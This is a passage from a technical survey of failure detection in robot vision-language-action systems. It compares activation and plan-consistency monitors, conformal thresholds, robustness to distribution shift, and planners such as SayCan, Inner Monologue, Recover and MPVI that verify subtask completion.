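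The length of a run can inflate scores like these. A simulator often stops a successful run as soon as the robot reaches the goal, while a failed run continues to the time limit. In tests reported in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs took 28, and the step count alone separated them perfectly. *SAFE* uses the highest score in the whole run, and a running total grows with time, so its results would be too high if its successful runs ended early.

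Comparing runs at a fixed time avoids this problem. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) retrained *SAFE* and other monitors for OpenVLA, an open-weight VLA, and scored 1,400 runs after exactly 60 actions, before any had ended. The running-total version of *SAFE* still had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks left out of training, so the activations contain information about failure beyond the length of the run.

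### Comparing successive plans

Many VLAs plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a VLA plans ten movements and carries out four, the last six overlap with the first six of its next plan. When the robot is doing well, the two plans usually agree where they overlap. If successive plans keep sending the gripper to different places, the attempt is probably failing.

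*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, an early monitor based on this idea. At each step it samples many possible plans, measures how far their distribution has shifted since the previous step, and adds up the shifts over the run. Sampling many plans is slow with a large VLA.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses only the plans the VLA already makes. It averages the gap between the two versions of the gripper's path and divides it by the planned speed, because a small disagreement matters more during slow, precise work. It then smooths the result over time so that one change of plan does not raise an alarm. A second test measures how far the VLA's activations are from those on its training data. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either measure is too high. It needs no examples of failure and adds 1 to 3 milliseconds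 per plan.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on six real tasks with two VLAs, using about 80 runs for each combination of task and VLA. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. It ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for one VLA and from 0.63 to 0.96 for the other. This measure rises when failures are more common, so the difference between the VLAs may not be due to the monitor. Comparing plans worked best when the robot moved jerkily, while the test on activations was often better when the robot repeated the same failed action.

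A change of plan can also show up too late to help. When Li, Tan and colleagues put a distracting mug in the scene, a plan-comparison score was no better than chance over the first five planning steps and became useful only after about eight. This is a weak test of VLA-FAIL, though, because their VLA carried out every plan in full. Consecutive plans did not overlap, so they could compare only the last movement of one plan with the first of the next.

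### A threshold from successful runs

These monitors produce a score, and the software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers commonly choose the threshold by conformal prediction, which requires only successful runs.

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 99 times. The software records the highest failure score from each run and sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to 10%, it sets the threshold at the 90th score. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others. Ten of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. In general, with n successful runs and a limit of α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

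Sentinel and VLA-FAIL use one threshold for the whole run. SAFE changes its threshold over time, because a score that is normal late in a run may indicate a problem near the start. A time-varying threshold works less well when runs differ in length or speed.

A false alarm rejects a run that would have succeeded, so it counts as a false negative here. The guarantee doesn't limit false positives, which usually do more harm. A monitor that gave every run a random score would keep false alarms to 10% and miss 90% of failures.

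Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set the threshold from both successes and failures. Their method looks for a threshold that should keep false alarms within a limit and catch a minimum share of failures in time, and it reports when none exists. It found no such threshold in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the limits chosen. This is useful to know before deployment, because ordinary conformal prediction would have supplied a threshold anyway.

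### Smooth movement, wrong result

A monitor of the controller can warn that execution is going wrong, but it doesn't check whether the subtask's condition holds. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that missed a bowl and then carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. Comparing the VLA's successive plans might not reveal the miss, because the VLA could have planned that path consistently. Its activations can sometimes reveal more. *SAFE*, which monitors activations, raised an alarm when OpenVLA similarly missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement.

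Other errors may leave no sign in the joint readings or the controller. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a VLA that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Agia and colleagues warn that a controller "may confidently place an object in the wrong location", so Sentinel also uses a VLM to watch the robot's progress on video. Together the two parts detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either part alone. The VLM took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough to stop a planner from moving on to the next subtask.

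If the planner gives the wrong instruction, the VLA may carry it out perfectly, leaving a monitor of the VLA with no failure to detect. Like the grasp and placement checks in RUIBench, these monitors are closer to action-level checks than to task-level ones. A planner that treated the absence of an alarm as proof of completion could make new false claims. An alarm is more useful as a reason to look again before accepting a claim of completion, though none of these studies measured how many of a planner's false claims this would prevent.

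### New lighting, clutter and wording

The conformal guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors or changed surroundings can break the guarantee.

In experiments by Podolinsky and colleagues, one common form of conformal prediction stayed within its limit on false alarms in 57% to 71% of cases on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. The results on familiar tasks are consistent with the guarantee, which applies on average and allows individual thresholds to miss the limit. On new tasks, the guarantee broke down. Their own method stayed within its limit on new tasks in 40% to 86% of the cases where it supplied a threshold, but it declined to supply one in some other cases.

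Warnings also come later on new tasks. At thresholds that allow false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs, the version of *SAFE* with a memory caught an average of 68% of failures in time on familiar simulated tasks and 40% on new ones. On a real robot, the figures were 45% and 25%, and random alarms could have caught up to about 20%. Podolinsky and colleagues counted only alarms raised before the failure, but a planner deciding whether a subtask is done could still use a later alarm.

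*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE* with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. The researchers measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With a VLA called π0 on a real arm, *SAFE* scored 0.41, while a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. *SAFE* was of little use in this test, even allowing that F1 favours constant alarms when failures are common and that the researchers had only 44 runs from the original conditions to train it.

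Including some altered runs when training the monitor and setting its threshold raised the score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With π0-FAST, a related VLA, the same method raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. The altered runs have to resemble the changes the robot will meet, and using them does not restore the guarantee.

A monitor can rank runs well under new conditions and still raise too many alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on seven kinds of change, including lighting, camera position and wording. After 60 actions it had an AUROC of 0.85, slightly better than *SAFE*. By then it had raised at least one alarm in 84% of the runs that went on to fail and 51% of those that went on to succeed. The score at the 60th action alone flagged 71% of failures and 13% of successes. Stopping at the first alarm would interrupt about half of the successful runs,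 for the same reason that repeated checks produce more false "done" verdicts.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a monitor on runs in which a black rectangle hid part of the camera image. It picked out the moments just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.97, but the AUROC fell to 0.69 when the image was shifted sideways or vertically instead. The monitor also averaged 3.3 warnings per run with unaltered images, though some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in about four in ten of those runs.

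New wording is a particular concern when a planner writes the commands. Li, Tan and colleagues found that rewording an instruction cut OpenVLA's success rate from 85.6% to 47.6% on one set of tasks, though a stronger version of the model lost only about one percentage point. They also tried a monitor that measured how much the VLA's planned movements changed with the wording. They set its threshold so that about 10% of planning steps would exceed it on one set of tasks, but 39% exceeded it on another.

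## Planners that check each step, from Inner Monologue to 2026

Detecting a failure helps only if the robot then responds usefully. Researchers have connected language-model planners to success detectors since 2022, and their results depend heavily on when the detector runs and what the robot does after the detector finds a subtask unfinished.

### Choosing steps without hearing the result

SayCan, an early Google system, had no success detector. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) used it to direct a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen. A language model, PaLM, scored each of the robot's skills by how likely it was to be the next useful step. A second model estimated each skill's chance of success in the current scene. The software multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, and added that skill's name to PaLM's prompt. It repeated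 this until the highest-scoring choice was "done".

The text therefore listed every skill the robot had run, whether or not it had worked. If the gripper closed beside a can, the list would still include "pick up the can". The second model might then give a low score to a step that needed the can, but PaLM received no information about the failure. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary feedback may be missing when a skill fails.

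In a practice kitchen, SayCan chose a valid plan for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot carried out 74% of the 101. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The robot completed 7 of the 15 longest instructions in each kitchen. Most failures on the longest instructions came from PaLM choosing "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought one object when the user wanted two.

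Those were false completion claims, but checking each skill might not have prevented them, because every skill the robot ran could have worked. PaLM had failed to account for what the instruction still required.

### Writing the result into the planner's text

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) gave the planner some of the missing information. When a detector judged that a skill had failed, the software added "success: no" to the planner's prompt. In some trials, the prompt also listed the objects in view.

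Inner Monologue compared this system with SayCan on a real kitchen robot. In some trials, people interfered to make a skill fail. The table shows the share of trials in which the robot completed the instruction.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success messages | With success messages and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Fetching or throwing away objects | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
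| Using drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Picking up objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Fetching or throwing away objects, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All trials | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Success messages helped mainly when people had made a skill fail. The percentages match 39 trials each for SayCan and the version with success messages alone. If those totals are right, successes rose with the messages from 11 to 12 out of 18 undisturbed trials, and from 1 to 7 out of 21 disturbed ones. The samples are small, and the experiment measures detection and retrying together, because SayCan had no explicit way to repeat a failed step.

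For the last column, people supplied the object lists because Huang and colleagues wanted to see how much accurate lists would help. Those results therefore do not show what the robot could have done on its own.

The kitchen detector used two models to reduce false positives. One received the instruction and the images from before and after the skill, and estimated the probability of success. The other received only the images and identified which of its skills the robot had performed. The detector reported success only if the probability was above a threshold and the second model identified the skill that the planner had ordered. A robot that picked up an apple instead of a can might pass the first test but fail the second.

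Some tasks require a planner to track which objects are visible as well as whether its last movement worked. Huang and colleagues tested a real robot arm on a tabletop, where it had to finish a tower of three blocks or sort fruit from bottles. It succeeded in 20% of runs when it listed the objects only once, at the start. The rate rose to 45% when it updated the list after each step, 40% with success messages alone, and 90% with both. The success messages led it to retry failed placements, while the updated lists revealed objects that other objects had hidden at the start. In the sorting task, the text also listed what the robot had already moved, which the researchers say the planner needed both to avoid stopping early and to stop once it had finished.

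In simulation, they also compared giving the planner a verdict on whether its latest placement succeeded with giving it a list of all the goals currently met. Averaged over eight tasks, the success rate was 38% with neither, 43% with the verdict and 51% with the list. On stacking all the blocks, the rates were 4%, 10% and 26%. A robot can knock over blocks it placed correctly earlier, and a verdict on the latest placement may not reveal this. The planner with the list also wrote out its reasoning, which may account for some of the difference.

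A planner should therefore check earlier subtasks again before it declares a whole job done. Checking helps only if the planner uses the results, and Huang and colleagues found that their planners sometimes ignored the feedback and called for skills involving objects that were not there.

### Rules that compare the scene before and after

*Recover* (Cornelio and Diab, 2024) used logical rules to detect failures. Its simulated robot worked in the kitchens of AI2-THOR, the simulator that VIGIL also uses. After each action, software described the scene in short statements, such as "apple on top of table", and then applied a rule for each known type of failure.

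Suppose the robot slices an apple with a knife. Before the action, one statement is that the knife is in the gripper. Slicing should not empty the gripper, so if it is empty afterwards, the robot must have dropped the knife, and the rule records a dropped object. The rule does not apply when the robot puts something down, because the gripper should then be empty.

The rules caught every failure in the 90 combinations of task and failure that Cornelio and Diab tested. This result is weak evidence of how well a real robot would detect failures, because the simulator supplied the exact label, location and state of each object and the correct name of every sound. They had also written rules for the same types of failure that they introduced.

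For comparison, a language model read descriptions of the scene before and after each step and judged whether the step had worked. This subgoal verifier was right only about half the time. The sample included only tasks with at most 20 steps, each containing a failure that the rules had caught. The verifier had to identify the failure at the correct step, so its errors could include both accepting a failed step and raising an alarm too early.

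A verifier that tossed a coin at every step would usually raise a false alarm before it reached the failure, so it would score below 50%. The language model's 50% is therefore not equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The result is still poor, and bad vision cannot explain it, because the model received exact text descriptions.

When the software detected a failure using the rules, it gave GPT-4 stored advice for that type of failure, along with the goal, the original plan and the current scene. GPT-4 then wrote a new plan. The robot recovered from about 70% of failures but completed only 59% of the easy tasks and 33% of the complex ones, which had more than 20 steps. Some new plans required two arms, although the robot had only one and this was in the prompt.

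Knowing the type of failure helped. A language-model planner without the rules or the stored advice replanned correctly in only 18% of the easy cases that Recover had corrected and 11% of those that Recover had detected but not corrected.

### Three safeguards for a soda can

*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*, from June 2026, describes MPVI, a household robot system. A language model divides the job into subtasks for driving and for handling objects. Conventional path-planning software drives the robot to each place, and a VLA then handles the objects there. A separate VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the handling is finished. If this check wrongly returns "yes", the robot drives away before the handling is finished.

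Suppose the robot's plan has two handling subtasks, "pick up the soda can" and "place the soda can in the trash can", followed by a subtask of driving to the next can. MPVI uses three safeguards to reduce the risk of a false "yes".

It phrases the condition as a state of the world, such as "there is one soda can in the trash can", which a single image may show. Judging whether "the robot placed the soda can in the trash can" would require the VLM to know what happened before the image. After the first can, the condition for the next one has to be that there are two cans in the trash can, or it would be true before the robot started.

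MPVI also checks only the state the robot needs before it drives on. The VLA receives both handling subtasks together, and the VLM never has to confirm that the robot picked up the can, because the robot must have done so if the can ends up in the trash. Skipping this intermediate check removes one opportunity for a false "yes".

Finally, the software uses the robot's own readings to decide when to check a step. For a placement, it queries the VLM after the gripper releases the object. For a subtask that ends with a grasp, it waits until the gripper stops closing while still partly open, which suggests that it is holding something. Without this trigger, the software might query the VLM many times while the robot was still reaching for the can, and repeated checks on an unfinished step raise the chance of at least one false "done".

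Here the gripper reading, an action-level signal, only determines when the task-level check happens and does not count as proof of success. If the can falls beside the trash can, the gripper has still released it, so the check takes place. The VLM should then answer "no", and the VLA continues.

These safeguards give the VLM an easier question at a better time, but it can still answer incorrectly. For instance, if the side of the trash can hides the soda can, even a well-timed image may not show enough to answer the question.

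### How much the checks contributed

The researchers tested MPVI on 50 simulated household tasks, with ten arrangements of each. The score is the share of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end. MPVI averaged a score 113% higher than a VLA that did both the driving and the handling. It did better on 31 tasks, equally well on 16 and worse on three.

Averaged across the per-task results, the share of goal conditions met rose from about 8% to 17% with MPVI, so most were still unmet. MPVI did not help where delicate handling was the main difficulty. For example, neither system met any of the goal conditions for attaching a camera to a tripod.

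A further experiment on 12 of the tasks replaced individual parts of the system. In one version, the VLM checked for completion every ten seconds instead of waiting for the gripper or arm. The table's averages are calculated from the scores for each task, and its last column is for the task of collecting soda cans in a trash can.

| Version | Average over 12 tasks | Soda cans |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 14.2% | 63% |
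| MPVI | 29.0% | 90% |
| MPVI with a check every ten seconds | 15.5% | 37% |
| MPVI with the VLA also driving | 20.1% | 70% |
| MPVI with exact object positions | 33.8% | 90% |

Checking at fixed intervals cut MPVI's average score by 47%, leaving it barely above the VLA alone overall and much worse on the soda-can task. The researchers report that false positives made the robot drive on too early, while false negatives kept the VLA in control when the path planner should have taken over. They do not count either kind of error, so the size of each effect is unknown.

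The difference may be due to the camera view as well as the timing. In a published example, the robot had to grasp a trash can. A check at a fixed time sent the VLM images from all three cameras, and the VLM answered "yes" because the trash can was visible, although the gripper had not closed. The triggered check came later and used the wrist camera, which gave a closer view of the grasp.

The experiment shows that the timing of MPVI's checks was important to its success, but not how much the VLM's verdict contributed, because every version had a checker. A useful comparison would have the robot drive on as soon as the gripper released the can, without asking the VLM. The individual contributions of the other two safeguards are also unknown, because the researchers did not test them separately.

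### Gemini Robotics-ER

Gemini Robotics-ER is Google DeepMind's series of VLMs for robot planning, and success detection is one of its central functions. The latest model in the series is Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July 2026. The company's newer Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November (Parada, 2026), is a VLA.

In their announcement, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model can now detect success and failure from video as well as still images, which they say should help it catch slips, spills and misalignments during an attempt. They also report that ER 2 had the highest accuracy of the models they compared. They chart the success-detection scores but do not describe the recordings, the balance of successes and failures, or the false-positive rate. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), refers readers back to the announcement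 for the results. The claimed improvement therefore cannot be compared with the scores in FailBench.

The announcement does give figures for two related tests. In one, the model placed video frames in five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Estimating progress this way could help a planner notice that a robot has stalled, but even a perfect score would not show that the model could tell a finished task from one that is 85% finished, because both belong in the top band.

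In the other test, ER 2 had to identify when a key event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3% and its average error was 0.96 seconds. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, suggests using this function to verify success and move to the next step. But asking when a task was completed assumes that it was. Hansen and Xu do not say whether the test included videos in which the event never happened, the cases that would reveal false completion claims.

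The previous model, ER 1.6, mistook many of one controller's successes for failed grasps in the study by Guru and colleagues. ER 2 may do better, but its published figures do not show whether it does. Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

### After a step is rejected

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes success detection as how a planner chooses between retrying a failed attempt and moving on. A planner has other options too, and the best choice depends on why the detector rejected the step.

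If the view is poor, the robot should usually look again before it moves anything, because the detector may have rejected a finished subtask and a retry could undo it. Graesser and Xu give an example of ER 1.6 using several cameras to judge whether a blue pen is in a black pen holder. Their scores don't show how much the extra views help, because the single-camera and multi-camera tests used different examples.

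A retry makes sense when the failure happened by chance and the scene still allows another attempt. This was often true in *Inner Monologue*, where the experimenters added random errors to the arm's movements on the table, so a second attempt could succeed simply because the error was smaller. If the robot misjudged the object's position, it needs a new estimate before it retries.

If repeating a failed action cannot work, the robot needs a new plan. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a robot was told to put any two blocks in a bowl. It first tried to lift a purple block that the experimenters had made too heavy for it. The detector could report that the attempt had failed, but the planner also needed the reason. After receiving the hint "the purple block is too heavy", the planner proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot completed the task.

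The same failure can call for different plans. Cornelio and Diab describe a robot that drops a cup. If the cup breaks, the robot should choose another, but if it is plastic, the robot can pick it up. Later steps may also need to change, since a dropped object may be dirty. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the robot succeeded more often when it could make new plans as well as retry.

It makes sense for a robot to ask a person when it needs information it cannot get by looking, such as which of two drinks the user wants. Asking may also be the only option when repeated attempts have failed. In a variant of *Inner Monologue*, the planner chose after each step whether to continue or ask a question. People could answer by confirming a fact about the scene or changing the goal. Huang and colleagues present these exchanges as case studies, which do not show how often the planner asked at the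 right time.

MPVI does less after a "no". The VLA keeps trying until its time runs out, then the software marks the subtask as failed and goes on to the next one. That is reasonable if the next subtask is independent, such as collecting another soda can. But if the robot has failed to pick up a trash can it is supposed to carry, going on has much the same effect as a false completion claim, even though the software has recorded the failure correctly.

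None of these studies compares all four responses on the same failures, so the best order to try them in is still a matter of judgement.

### When detection does not raise success

A planner that detects a failure may still be unable to fix it. In Recover, the rules caught every failure, but the robot left two thirds of the complex tasks unfinished because many of the new plans did not work.

In the earlier ten-step job, a detector's benefit depends heavily on how often repairs work. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time, the robot can try once to repair each failure the detector catches, and checking does not damage finished work. Without a detector, the chance of completing all ten steps is 11%. A perfect detector would raise it only to 13% if repairs worked as rarely as the automatic corrections in RUIBench, where 2 of 32 recovered the failed grasp. A detector that caught only half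 the failures would raise it to 20% if half the repairs worked.

The perfect detector would hardly change the success rate, but it would still be useful because it would let the robot report the failure and stop before a dangerous or irreversible step.

Checking and recovery also take time, but these studies provide little data on how much. In 20 episodes where MPVI and the VLA alone met the same share of goal conditions, MPVI took 9.8% less simulated time. This comparison covers the whole system, including the path planner, so it does not show how long the checks took. Simulated time also may not include the wait for a VLM's answer, which would delay a real robot.

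In the cases Cornelio and Diab priced, Recover cost between 6 and 28 cents, while the system that used a language model for both checking and replanning cost from 14 cents to more than $5, the limit the researchers had set. The language-model verifier made a query after every step until it detected a failure.
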